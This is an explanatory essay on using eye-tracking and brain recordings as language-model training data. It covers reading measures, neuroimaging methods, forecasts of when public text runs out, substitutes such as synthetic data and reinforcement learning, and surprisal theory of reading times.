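# Eye-tracking and brain recordings as training data for language models when text runs short

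## What is recorded when a person reads?

Cognitive data are recordings of what people's eyes, hands or brains do while they process language. Psychologists and linguists have long collected them to study reading. In 1878, the French ophthalmologist Émile Javal noticed that the eyes cross a line of text in jerks rather than smoothly. More recently, some researchers have proposed adding records of how people read to the training data of language models, which learn mostly from human-written text, because the public stock of such text is finite. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis (2025) argue in *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* that these signals could enrich existing datasets and reduce the amount of training data a model needs.

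### How developers train a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, chunks of characters that average about three quarters of an English word. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.2 gives about 1.6. An optimiser repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty. The correct answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label anything and developers can use text in bulk. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), Meta pretrained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a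 word per token, that is about 11 trillion words.

After pretraining, a language model is good at continuing a text but unreliable at following instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically instructions paired with good responses. Many add another step, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes. People rank several answers to the same prompt, a separate "reward model" learns from thousands of these rankings to predict which answers people prefer, and developers use its scores to train the language model towards those answers. Cognitive data could in principle be used at any of these stages, but the stages use very different amounts of data. A few thousand recorded sentences would be too few to matter in pretraining, though they might make a difference to a reward model.

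### One sentence through an eye tracker

Most people who read the invented sentence "While Anna painted the kitchen caught fire" first assume that Anna is painting the kitchen. When they reach "caught", they realize that the kitchen must be the subject of a new clause. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, call this a garden-path sentence. It is a useful example because it provokes most of the things that eyes do during reading.

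The reader sits in front of a screen, often with their chin on a rest. An eye tracker shines infrared light at the eye, and a fast camera films the dark pupil and the bright reflection from the cornea. To convert their positions in the camera image into positions on the screen, the experimenter asks the reader to look at a series of dots in known places, and software works out the mapping. Schotter and Dillon (2025), in *A beginner’s guide to eye tracking for psycholinguistic studies of reading*, prefer an error smaller than the width of one character, because only a single space separates neighbouring words. People slouch and shift, so the experimenter has to keep checking the accuracy.

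The tracker's raw output is a series of samples, each with a time, a horizontal coordinate and a vertical coordinate. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (Frenkel, Falah and colleagues, 2026) uses datasets recorded with EyeLink trackers at 1,000 samples a second. At that rate, if our reader takes 2.4 seconds to read the sentence, the file has about 2,400 rows, none of which identifies the word being read.

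Getting from these samples to words takes two more stages, which Jakobi, Reich and colleagues (2026) describe in *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading*, a survey of reading datasets. Software first groups the samples into fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot, and saccades, the jumps in between. One common algorithm treats a run of samples as a fixation if they all fall inside a small window on the screen. Others use speed, because the eye moves much faster in a saccade. Fixations average 200 to 250 milliseconds (ms). Saccades last 20 to 35 ms in English and move the gaze forward about seven to nine letters. The reader takes in little or nothing during a saccade.

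Researchers then match fixations to words by drawing a box around each word on the screen and assigning each fixation to the box it lands in. The box usually includes the space before the word, on the assumption that a reader whose eye rests on a gap is attending to the next word. This produces a scanpath, the ordered sequence of fixations, from which researchers calculate reading measures for each word. Here is what the results for our sentence might look like, using invented numbers.

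| Word | Fixations, numbered in order (ms) | First fixation duration | Gaze duration | Go-past time | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| While | 1st: 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Anna | 2nd: 210 | 210 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| painted | 3rd: 240; 7th: 190 | 240 | 240 | 240 | 430 |
| the | none (skipped) | – | – | – | – |
| kitchen | 4th: 220; 5th: 130; 8th: 170 | 220 | 350 | 350 | 520 |
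| caught | 6th: 310; 9th: 180 | 310 | 310 | 850 | 490 |
| fire | 10th: 260 | 260 | 260 | 260 | 260 |

First fixation duration is the length of the reader's first fixation on a word. Gaze duration adds up all the fixations on a word before the eyes first leave it, so "kitchen" gets 220 plus 130, or 350 ms. Go-past time runs from when the eyes first land on a word until they move past it to the right, including any time spent rereading earlier words. This is why "caught" has a go-past time of 850 ms, although the reader first looked at it for only 310 ms. Total reading time adds up every fixation on the word, including those made when the eyes return to it later.

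The seventh fixation follows a regression, or backward jump, from "caught" to "painted". Regressions make up 10 to 15% of saccades, and most go back only a word or two. Researchers still disagree about the purpose of the longer ones. The reader may be re-examining the words that caused trouble, or may just be taking more time to work out the sentence.

The gap in the row for "the" is also normal. Readers skip about 30% of words, and they skip "the" about half the time. Schotter and Dillon point out that readers still process a skipped word to some extent during the previous fixation, which often lasts longer as a result. Anyone preparing a dataset has to decide how to record skips, because entering zero mixes skipping with fixation time in one column, and leaving the cell blank discards data.

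Small technical choices like this one can change the measurements considerably. If the software ignores fixations shorter than 150 ms, the fifth fixation disappears and the gaze duration of "kitchen" falls from 350 to 220 ms. With a 50 ms threshold, the fixation is kept. Jakobi and colleagues use the same two thresholds to show why datasets processed with the same algorithm may still not be comparable, and they treat raw samples as the minimum that a laboratory should publish. Comparability matters more for training data than for a single experiment, because a developer who wants a lot of recorded reading will have to pool it from many laboratories.

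Schotter and Dillon warn against treating each measure as a gauge of one mental process, such as gaze duration for word recognition or regressions for confusion. The same difficulty can affect several measures, each of which can also reflect other difficulties. The reader's task matters too, since the extra time people spend on rare words shrinks when they skim for the gist and grows when they proofread. A recording therefore reflects the text, the reader and the reader's purpose, and a model trained on it learns from their combined effects.

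Psycholinguists also have methods that need no camera. In the best known, self-paced reading, the reader presses a key to reveal each new word, and any ordinary computer can log the time between presses. Reading this way is slower than natural reading, and the data are much coarser than eye-tracking data. Our sentence would yield seven durations, and in the usual version the reader couldn't skip "the" or go back to "painted".

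### Recording the brain during reading

Eye movements are behaviour, so researchers have to infer the processing behind them. Brain recordings measure that processing more directly, but the signal is much noisier. The three methods most relevant here all record from outside the skull. The comparison below follows Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and human brain*.

| Method | What it records | Timing | Spatial detail | Main difficulties |
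|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Voltage at electrodes on the scalp | Milliseconds | Centimetres | Skull and scalp weaken and smear the signal |
| MEG (magnetoencephalography) | Magnetic fields from neural currents | Milliseconds | Under a centimetre at best | Expensive equipment; largely blind to deep structures |
| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Changes in blood oxygen | Seconds | Millimetres | Delayed and indirect; heartbeat and breathing add noise |

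fMRI shows fairly well where in the brain activity occurred, but it is poor at showing which word triggered it. The blood response it measures peaks several seconds after the neurons fire, while our reader finishes the whole sentence in 2.4 seconds. Each fMRI image therefore blends all the words read over several seconds. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason fMRI cannot pick out single words precisely.

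EEG and MEG are fast enough, but in natural reading the brain's responses to successive words overlap. One of the best-studied brain responses to language is the N400, a change in voltage that is typically larger when a word is unpredictable or fits its context badly. It appears roughly 300 to 500 ms after the reader sees the word. In the table, the eyes leave "painted" after 240 ms, so the reader is already looking at "kitchen" when the N400 for "painted" appears. *Refixation behavior in naturalistic viewing* puts the usual interval between saccades at 200 to 300 ms, which is too short for one response to fade before the next begins, so the electrodes record the sum of the responses. Eye movements also add electrical interference.

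Many experimenters get round this by showing the text one word at a time in a fixed place, which separates the words in time. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* uses MEG recordings of eight people who read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel this way, 5,176 words at half a second each, or about 43 minutes of reading. Unlike in normal reading, the reader spends as long on "the" as on "kitchen" and can never look back. Experimenters can instead record eye movements and EEG together and line up the brain signal with the start of each fixation. According to *How the Dominant Reading Direction Changes Parafoveal Processing*, this technique and better ways of removing eye-movement interference have made it possible to study natural reading with EEG.

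Results from d'Ascoli and colleagues give a good idea of how noisy these signals are. They trained a neural network on EEG and MEG recordings from 723 people to guess which word a person was reading or hearing. From a single presentation of a word, with 250 candidates, the network's top ten guesses included the right word 37% of the time at best, compared with 4% by chance. When the researchers averaged its predictions over eight occurrences of the same word, the figure rose to nearly 80% for one dataset, of people listening to stories. The recordings therefore contain a good deal of information about the words, but noise obscures most of it in a single recording, so recovering it requires repetition. The network did better with MEG than with EEG, although the researchers had no dataset in which people read or heard the same texts under both methods.

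They also found reading easier to decode than listening, but part of the advantage probably comes from what words look like. When the network guessed the wrong word, its guess had the right length more often if people had read the sentence than if they had heard the same sentence aloud. A language model already has the text, so it gains nothing from a brain signal that reveals a word's length.

### Rare and scarce

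Lopez-Cardona and colleagues write that eye-tracking data are often insufficient for training machine-learning models, which they attribute to expensive equipment and privacy concerns. The data are therefore rare by the standards of machine learning. Rarity alone doesn't make them scarce in the economist's sense, which also requires that people want them.

Cognitive data has to meet two conditions, and each needs its own evidence. First, developers must want the recordings, which depends on whether training with them produces a better model than spending the same money on something else. Second, the recordings must stay hard to supply, which depends on how much an hour of recorded reading costs and whether anything cheaper could replace it.

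## Is the text for training language models running out?

Developers have more reason to want recordings of readers if they are short of ordinary text. The best-known estimate of the supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Villalobos, Ho and other researchers affiliated with the research group Epoch AI. They put the effective stock, meaning the public human text that developers can usefully train on, at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If datasets kept growing as they had, the researchers thought it 80% likely that training datasets would grow to the size of the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median year of 2028.

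### From web pages to usable tokens

Because nobody has counted the pages on the web, Villalobos and colleagues started from Google's index. They estimated its size by taking words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew and looking up how many results Google reported for each. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, but different words gave quite different answers, and the 95% interval runs from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about four bytes, so 250 billion pages hold some 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which carried the uncertainty in each input through to the result, gave a median of 510 trillion.

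Much of that text is too poor to train on. The researchers judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without losing much, based on experiments in which others filtered web text more and more strictly. They then raised their estimate because a model can learn from the same text more than once. Experiments from 2023 suggested that repetition could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. The researchers capped the gain at five times, since anything higher would take a wasteful number of passes through the text. For example, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and tripling that amount through repetition gives about 300 trillion.

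The effective stock therefore counts the same good text several times. It contains more like 50 to 200 trillion tokens of distinct text.

The estimate of available text is also uncertain. In 2022 the group estimated that there were only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that models would use them up by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections such as books and scientific papers, and that repeating text during training did little harm. The web itself hardly changed, but the group's estimate rose thirtyfold in two years, mostly because of those two findings.

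### Why smaller models use up text sooner

To forecast demand, Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections. One simply extends the past, in which training datasets had grown about 2.4 times a year. The other starts from computing power. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each token and each parameter (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and a 2022 study found that a fixed budget of operations produces the best model when there are about 20 tokens per parameter. Put together, these give the best dataset size for a budget of C operations:

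D = √(20C / 6)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations needs about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the effective stock of text that the researchers expected by 2028.

Many developers depart from this rule. A smaller model costs less to run, so a company with many users may prefer to train a smaller model on more text, even though the same training budget could have produced a slightly better one. Researchers call this overtraining. With a fixed training budget, raising the number of tokens per parameter fivefold shrinks the model by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and increases the dataset by the same factor.

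| Tokens per parameter | Text needed for the same training budget | Year models use the whole stock |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (compute-optimal) | 1× | 2028 |
| 100 (5× overtrained) | 2.2× | 2027 |
| 2,000 (100× overtrained) | 10× | 2025 |

Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. That is 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the compute-optimal ratio. The largest models tend to be less overtrained because overtraining them costs so much, so the last row is an extreme case.

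### Has the forecast held up?

Training datasets have grown roughly as forecast, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. Epoch AI's table of training datasets lists 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025. This is 2.4 times as many in a year, which matches the forecast's historical growth rate. Other large models of 2025 used less. Meta's Llama 4, which also learned from images, used 30 trillion tokens, Zhipu's GLM 4.5 used 23 trillion and Moonshot's Kimi K2 used 16 trillion. If datasets keep growing 2.4 times a year from Qwen3's size, they will reach 300 trillion tokens in the autumn of 2027. At 3.7 times a year, Epoch AI's current figure for the long-run trend in language modelling, they will reach that size around the end of 2026.

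An estimate based on computing power gives a similar date. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In the forecast, the text runs out when training runs are a hundred times larger. At the recent growth rate of about fivefold a year, they would reach that size in just under three years.

All of this is extrapolated from models released by the summer of 2025. It is hard to check against newer ones because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the dataset sizes of several of their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day, so the larger figure is poor evidence that anyone is close to the limit. Still, distinct text may be scarcer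 than the headline number implies. If Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens were all different and all from the public web, Alibaba had already used between 18% and 70% of the good text there.

Later forecasts fall in the same range. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, says public text could plausibly run out before 2027, and *Slowdown After 2028* puts the date around 2029. Stanford HAI notes that some leading researchers think the good text has already run out, which they call "peak data".

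People may also be writing less new text online. In the two years after ChatGPT appeared, new questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow fell from over 200,000 a month to under 50,000, according to *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. Stanford HAI cites an estimate by the firm Graphite that AI has written more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. The shortage is worse in some languages. Chinese makes up just 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and Beijing has a plan running to 2028 to build national datasets.

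Yet models kept improving through 2025 and 2026. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues plausibly that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good web text, but that new techniques, especially reinforcement learning, kept up the overall pace. A shortage of text makes substitutes more valuable, and developers have several of them.

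### Getting more from the same text

The easiest substitute for new text is to train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarizes the 2023 result that the stock estimate relies on. With the models and data tested in those experiments, up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, but after that the gains shrank quickly. With too many passes, a model overfits, meaning it memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else.

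Researchers have since found ways to get more out of limited text when computing power is plentiful. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) relies mainly on much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and makes memorizing harder. The best value was 30 times the usual one. The researchers also trained several models separately and combined their predictions. Together with repetition and larger models, these changes matched the baseline's results with 5.17 times less data. Running several models at once takes a lot of computing power, but a single model an eighth of the size, trained to imitate the group, kept 83% of the benefit from combining them.

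Those experiments used 200 million tokens, and Qwen3's dataset is 180,000 times larger. The researchers project that the saving will persist with more data, but nobody has published a test near that scale. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) goes up to 3 billion tokens and finds that the best results can take a very long series of adjustments to the model. Each adjustment has to wait for the one before, so more chips don't necessarily make the training finish in time. The 300 trillion figure already includes repetition, so only improvements over ordinary repetition would push the date back.

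Developers can instead keep the dataset fixed and make the model bigger. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve a model by up to as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power would if the model and dataset grew together, but that it would take 100 to 1,000 times more computing power. They expect this approach to keep models improving, at a declining rate, for three to six years.

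Better data selection also helps, though how much is disputed. Stanford HAI credits it for the performance of Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It calls the model comparable to Grok 4 on several benchmarks, despite having nearly 90 times fewer parameters. That description is generous, at least in mathematics, where Stanford HAI's own chart shows Olmo 3 scoring 78.1% on the 2025 edition of a school competition and Grok 4 scoring 92.7%. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought the gains from selecting data were usually modest, and smaller than those from tripling the dataset.

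### Text written by models

Language models can produce text in any quantity. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, about three times as many as Meta used to pretrain Llama 3. But it is unclear whether a model can learn anything from such text that it couldn't have learned from the human writing it is based on. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues that synthetic data is only a compressed form of its source.

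In pretraining, the evidence mostly supports those who doubt that synthetic text can replace human text. When researchers made that replacement, models could deteriorate from one generation to the next, losing the variety of the original text. Keeping human text in the mixture prevents this. Stanford HAI reports that mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster but doesn't produce a better final model than human text does. Models trained only on synthetic text have done well when they were small or built for a narrow task, but the report finds no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully make up for a shortage of human text.

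Synthetic text has a much better record in the training stages after pretraining. Stanford HAI cites a growing number of studies from 2025 in which it improved fine-tuning, reasoning and the handling of long documents. It works best where a program can check the output, as in mathematics and code, because developers can discard the mistakes. IFP's argument is weaker there because the check adds information that the model did not supply.

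### Private text and paid experts

Far more writing exists in private than in public. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens in total, and that messaging apps such as WhatsApp hold about the same. Adding both to the web would bring the raw total to around 3 quadrillion, but would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand more than doubles every year. They also doubt that developers could use much of this text, because training on people's messages would seriously breach their privacy, the writing is probably worse than web text, and competing companies control it. Images, video and audio would also delay the shortage only briefly. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that they could plausibly triple the available data, which would cover about 15 months of growth if demand rises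 2.4 times a year.

Licensing deals are smaller and more selective. In May 2025 the New York Times agreed to let Amazon train on its articles, and Meta was reportedly in talks with other news organizations soon after. AI companies have also been buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, according to *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* in the Chinese trade outlet 钛媒体. Stefaan Verhulst, writing for Data Stewards (2026), describes data owners closing off access and moving towards negotiated, often exclusive deals. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* estimates that AI has so far used less than 0.01% of all data, with most of what is useful locked inside organizations such as hospitals. OpenMined has an interest in saying so, since it promotes ways of giving AI access to such data. Hospital records are also a poor replacement for general text and would be most useful for training a medical model.

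Companies could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Those words would amount to less than a third of the effective stock.

The data that companies buy from people is much more specialized. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, has moved from crowdsourced workers to people with professional credentials. In his 2026 essay *A Stargate for Data*, Will Depue estimates total spending on data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year and expects developers to spend over $100 billion a year on data by 2030. *Feeding the machine* reports that Mercor, one of these vendors, announced $500 million in annualized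 revenue in September. Depue repeats a rumour that this figure has since reached $2 billion.

A rough calculation shows that this market has little to do with bulk text. Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour (an invented figure) and types nonstop at 40 words a minute. Then $7 billion buys about 170 billion words, less than 1% of Qwen3's training data. Buyers wouldn't pay that much for ordinary prose, so they must think experts provide something the web doesn't, and the growth in spending suggests they haven't been disappointed so far. IFP, however, sees only incremental improvements at considerable cost. That may be true, but as Depue points out, a dataset that makes a model 1% better can be worth a great deal if it turns a system that does 99% of a job into one that does all of it.

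### Problems instead of text

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers needs problems rather than prose. For example, the model attempts a programming exercise many times, a program tests each attempt, and the optimiser adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to write a solution, and the model can find better ones than people have written. Training on a modest collection of problems can also make use of a large amount of computing power.

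Of all the substitutes, this one has most plausibly kept progress going, but how widely it works is less certain. *Slowdown After 2028* cites signs that it mostly brings out abilities the model already had from pretraining, in which case the supply of text would still limit what models can do. That is hard to reconcile with models' progress in mathematics in 2026, but mathematics is where answers are easiest to check. Forethought thinks that what a model learns on one kind of task still transfers to others only to a fairly limited extent, so a company that wants to automate a complicated job may have to build practice tasks for most parts of it.

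Depue thinks that developers are quickly running out of hard tasks for reinforcement learning, and that human experts already supply a large share. He also attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to focused collection of tasks and good text. So although reinforcement learning has reduced the need for human-written text, developers now need people to write problems.

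### What developers still need from people

Forethought divides data shortages into three kinds: too little data of a familiar sort, data that shows a skill at too low a level, and no data that shows the skill at all. Pretraining has the first kind of shortage, but there is little sign that developers will pay people to write more text. Repeating data, using larger models and generating synthetic text are imperfect solutions, but all are far cheaper than commissioning trillions of words. The billions of dollars that developers pay vendors go mainly toward the other two shortages, buying difficult problems, demonstrations by specialists, and judgements of work that no program can grade. Some of this data is already closer to a recording than to a text. Forethought suggests that automating AI research could involve recording what researchers do on their computer screens.

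Recording people's eye movements or brain activity as they read adds no new text. To be useful for pretraining, these recordings would have to help a model learn more from the text it already has, and they would compete with techniques such as stronger weight decay, which require only computing power. The recordings look more promising as a source of human judgements. Companies already pay people to say which of two answers reads better, and eye movements might reveal some of those preferences without anyone having to ask.

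## What could a reader's eyes or brain add to the text?

If a hundred people read the sentence about Anna and the kitchen in front of an eye tracker, the experimenter gets about a thousand fixations on the same seven words. A recording of someone reading annotates text that already exists, so it can help only by increasing how much the model learns from each token.

If a text comes with eye-tracking data, a model can learn to predict both the next token and how long people looked at each word, which gives the optimiser a second error to reduce. This is worthwhile if reducing the second error also makes the model better at something developers care about, but not if the recording is mostly noise or the model could already predict it from the text.

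To matter in pretraining, a small set of recordings would also have to change how a model processes all the other text it sees. Even if recording people's eye movements made a word as useful as two ordinary words, which is a generous assumption, researchers would have to record people reading 110 billion words to save 1% of the 11 trillion words that Meta used for Llama 3.

### Where the idea came from

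The proposal is older than the current worries about running out of text. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen set it out in the 2018 essay *WBE and DRL*, crediting an online commentator called starspawn0. The title refers to whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular person's brain in software, and deep reinforcement learning. Branwen suggests an approach between the two, in which developers guide the training of ordinary neural networks with "side data" from eye movements and brain recordings. With recordings from many people, a network could learn what their brains have in common instead of imitating one person.

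Most of Branwen's examples involve images, music or driving. For instance, a network that learns where drivers look doesn't have to discover from scratch which parts of a street matter. But the essay also lists earlier experiments with language. In 2014, Fyshe and colleagues built a model of word meanings from text and brain recordings, and in 2016 Klerke and colleagues trained a model to both shorten sentences and predict readers' gaze. The essay also cites a Wired article on how tracking readers' eye movements can help computers learn.

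Branwen was enthusiastic about the long run but found it surprising that these prototypes worked at all, and suspected that some simpler method with far more data would usually do better. That was a good guess for language models, since much of their later progress came from larger models and more text.

Hollenstein, Barrett and Beinborn (2020), in *Towards best practices for leveraging human language processing signals*, argued that language software lacked abilities that people use automatically when they read or listen, and that recordings of people processing language could improve it. Language models have since acquired many of those abilities from text alone, so anyone making this argument now has to identify something that text still doesn't provide.

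### Donoso's argument

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, tries to do this. Donoso, who works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies in Lausanne, writes A(t) for everything a person observably does over time, including speaking and writing, B(t) for the same person's brain activity, and B\*(t) for the part of that activity that recordings capture. The argument then runs as follows:

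1. All voluntary actions originate in the brain, so A(t) is a subset of B(t).
2. Recordings approximate brain activity, so B\*(t) approximates B(t).
3. B\*(t) may therefore contain elements of B(t) that are missing from A(t), such as a person's hesitations, their confidence, or the words they considered and rejected.
4. Today's models learn about human thought only from A(t), which may explain some of their failures. Adding B\*(t) to their training could correct these.

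The recordings would supplement text with what it leaves out. Someone with unlimited recordings could in principle reconstruct every text ever written, but Donoso dismisses this as pointless because text is several orders of magnitude cheaper and more abundant than brain data.

The first premise is loosely worded, since typing a sentence is not literally brain activity, but the argument only requires that actions depend on the brain. Noise is a bigger problem for the second premise. The network that d'Ascoli and colleagues trained usually failed to recover even the word from a single presentation, and a word is much easier to recover than the reader's confidence in it. The third premise is almost certainly true but establishes very little, because a recording also contains blinks, heartbeats and unrelated thoughts, which are absent from the text but would not improve a language model.

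The fourth step is the weakest, because A(t) covers one person's actions, while a language model learns from the writing of millions. When a writer hesitates between "big" and "large", the finished sentence doesn't show the hesitation, but other people's sentences show how often each word is used in similar contexts. The behaviour of many people may therefore contain much of the information missing from one person's.

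Donoso's main example is a person choosing their next word, and a recording of that person might reveal some of the causes of the text. A newspaper reader's brain activity shows how they understood the article, which may be informative, but it doesn't show the hidden process that produced the words, because the reader had no part in writing them.

Donoso borrows a test from earlier work by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, which holds that brain data are worth collecting if they become cheaper than behavioural data or if they contain information that people's behaviour cannot reveal. Text is much cheaper than brain recordings, so the case for recordings depends on finding such information.

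### Brain signals as feedback and as reasoning

Donoso proposes two methods that would use small amounts of brain data where they might help most. One, "reinforcement learning from human brain", adds brain signals to the human ratings that train a reward model. Raters would wear EEG caps or lie in an fMRI scanner while reading the answers. Developers could use brain signals associated with value as extra evidence of what a rater prefers, and signals of confidence to decide how much weight to give each rating. Alternatively, they could train the reward model to predict the brain signals as well as the ratings. An eye tracker would show which part of the answer the rater was reading when a signal occurred, so developers could reward or penalise individual passages.

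"Chain of thought from human brain" applies the same idea to reasoning. Researchers would record people as they solve problems and look for signals of how reliable they think their current approach is. A model could learn to continue a line of reasoning when that signal is high, try another when it is low, and break off a subproblem when it is in between. Donoso acknowledges that hard problems can take people hours or days, while recording sessions are much shorter, so what a model learned from short problems might not carry over to long ones.

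Donoso reports no experiments with either method, though work related to the first is under way. Since 2010, researchers have used error and reward signals from EEG to train robots, and *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) is about an interface between EEG and a language model.

The feedback method is more practical than the reasoning method, since Donoso expects EEG to add only slightly to the cost of a rating session. But a developer can also ask raters how confident they are, which takes one more click. To be worth recording, a brain signal would have to be more accurate than the rater's own report or reveal something the rater doesn't notice. The reasoning method has stronger alternatives, because people can write down their steps, and reinforcement learning already improves models' reasoning without human demonstrations.

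### Cognitive dark matter

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, make a more selective case, starting from the observation that AI systems are excellent at some hard tasks and poor at some easy ones. In late 2025, they asked leading models to write an app for practising simple chess endgames. The models produced working boards but often filled them with illegal positions, which they could have caught using a chess library already in the code. The researchers expected newer models to fix this particular mistake. They attribute such failures to "cognitive dark matter", their term for brain functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Their list includes monitoring one's own performance, switching strategies, learning throughout life, and understanding other people's minds and emotions.

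Mineault and colleagues propose three sources of data: estimates of hidden mental variables from models of human behaviour, process-tracing data such as eye movements and spoken commentary, and brain recordings paired with behaviour. They treat brain activity, X, as the cause of both text, Y, and other behaviour, Z. Someone who picks the right answer in a multiple-choice test may have compared all the options or simply guessed, and the answer sheet looks the same either way. Eye movements could distinguish the two. In general, Y and Z together narrow down X better than Y alone, provided, as they state explicitly, that Z contains something that Y does not. Any annotation of text has to meet the same condition.

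Their argument gives little support to recording people as they read ordinary text. Using an existing classification, they place language comprehension among the abilities that AI has largely mastered. In the 21 intensive brain-imaging datasets they reviewed, most of the tasks involved vision or language, where models need the least help. They would rather start with about 500 hours of recordings of people doing complex tasks, perhaps games, as a test before anyone pays for more. They concede that ordinary AI research might solve the problem before neuroscience can contribute much.

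### Reading times and surprisal

Claims about hidden thoughts are hard to check, but there is a well-developed theory of what reading times contain. Surprisal theory, which psycholinguists developed in the 2000s, holds that the effort of processing a word depends on how unexpected it is. Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, give the usual definition:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

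A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/256 has 8 bits. Halving the probability adds one bit, and according to the theory, each bit adds the same amount of reading time. If a reader spent 200 ms on a completely predictable word and 4 ms more for each bit (both figures are invented), they would spend 208 ms on the 2-bit word and 232 ms on the 8-bit word.

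Surprisal is also the penalty that pretraining is meant to reduce, expressed in a different unit. If the theory is right, the time a person spends reading a word is a noisy measurement of the penalty they would receive if their predictions were scored the same way.

Researchers can't directly observe the probabilities a reader assigns to words, so they use a language model's instead. They first predict reading times from simple properties such as a word's length and frequency, then add the model's surprisal and see how much the predictions improve. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reports that Wilcox and colleagues found an improvement in eleven languages, and that Shain and colleagues found a straight-line relationship between surprisal and reading time in more than 2.2 million data points from English readers.

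It is less clear how much of surprisal's apparent effect depends on context. Michaelov and Levy, in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), cite evidence that word frequency alone can account for much of it. A developer can get word frequencies by counting words in a corpus.

### Why better models fit readers worse

For several years, the language models that were best at predicting text were also best at predicting reading times. Since about 2022, studies of larger models have found that the better a model predicts text, the worse it predicts reading times. Oh and Linzen, in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026), argue that newer models predict words much better than people can, so they easily predict words that slow people down. In one family of models, the fit to reading times was best after about 2 billion tokens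 of training, while Llama 3 trained on 7,500 times as many.

One of their examples is the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". Many readers don't know where Presley was born. With invented probabilities, and the same invented reading speeds as before, the comparison might look like this:

| | Probability of "Tupelo" | Surprisal (bits) | Predicted reading time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
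| Reader who doesn't know the fact | 1/256 | 8 | 232 |
| Small language model | 1/64 | 6 | 224 |
| Large language model | 9/10 | 0.15 | 201 |

The large model predicts the text best but is the worst at predicting how people read it. The pattern is similar in real data, where larger models underestimate how long people spend on proper names. Oh and Linzen attribute this to long-term memory. A child has encountered at most about 100 million words of English by age 12, and people forget most sentences they read. A language model can memorise a passage after seeing it a handful of times.

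Models also have far better short-term memory than people, because they can look back at every earlier word in their context. When a passage repeats, a large model predicts the second occurrence almost perfectly, but people speed up much less than those predictions would suggest. Garden-path sentences, such as the one about Anna, give people far more trouble than large models predict, possibly because the models can keep several interpretations available at once.

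Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their explanation preliminary because most of it comes from people reading ordinary texts, without controls on what the readers knew or had to remember. Michaelov and Levy offer another explanation. They think reading times mostly follow simple statistics about short runs of words, which large models have moved beyond. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) also describes a bias in the other direction, in which larger models overestimate the time people spend on function words such as "the" and "of".

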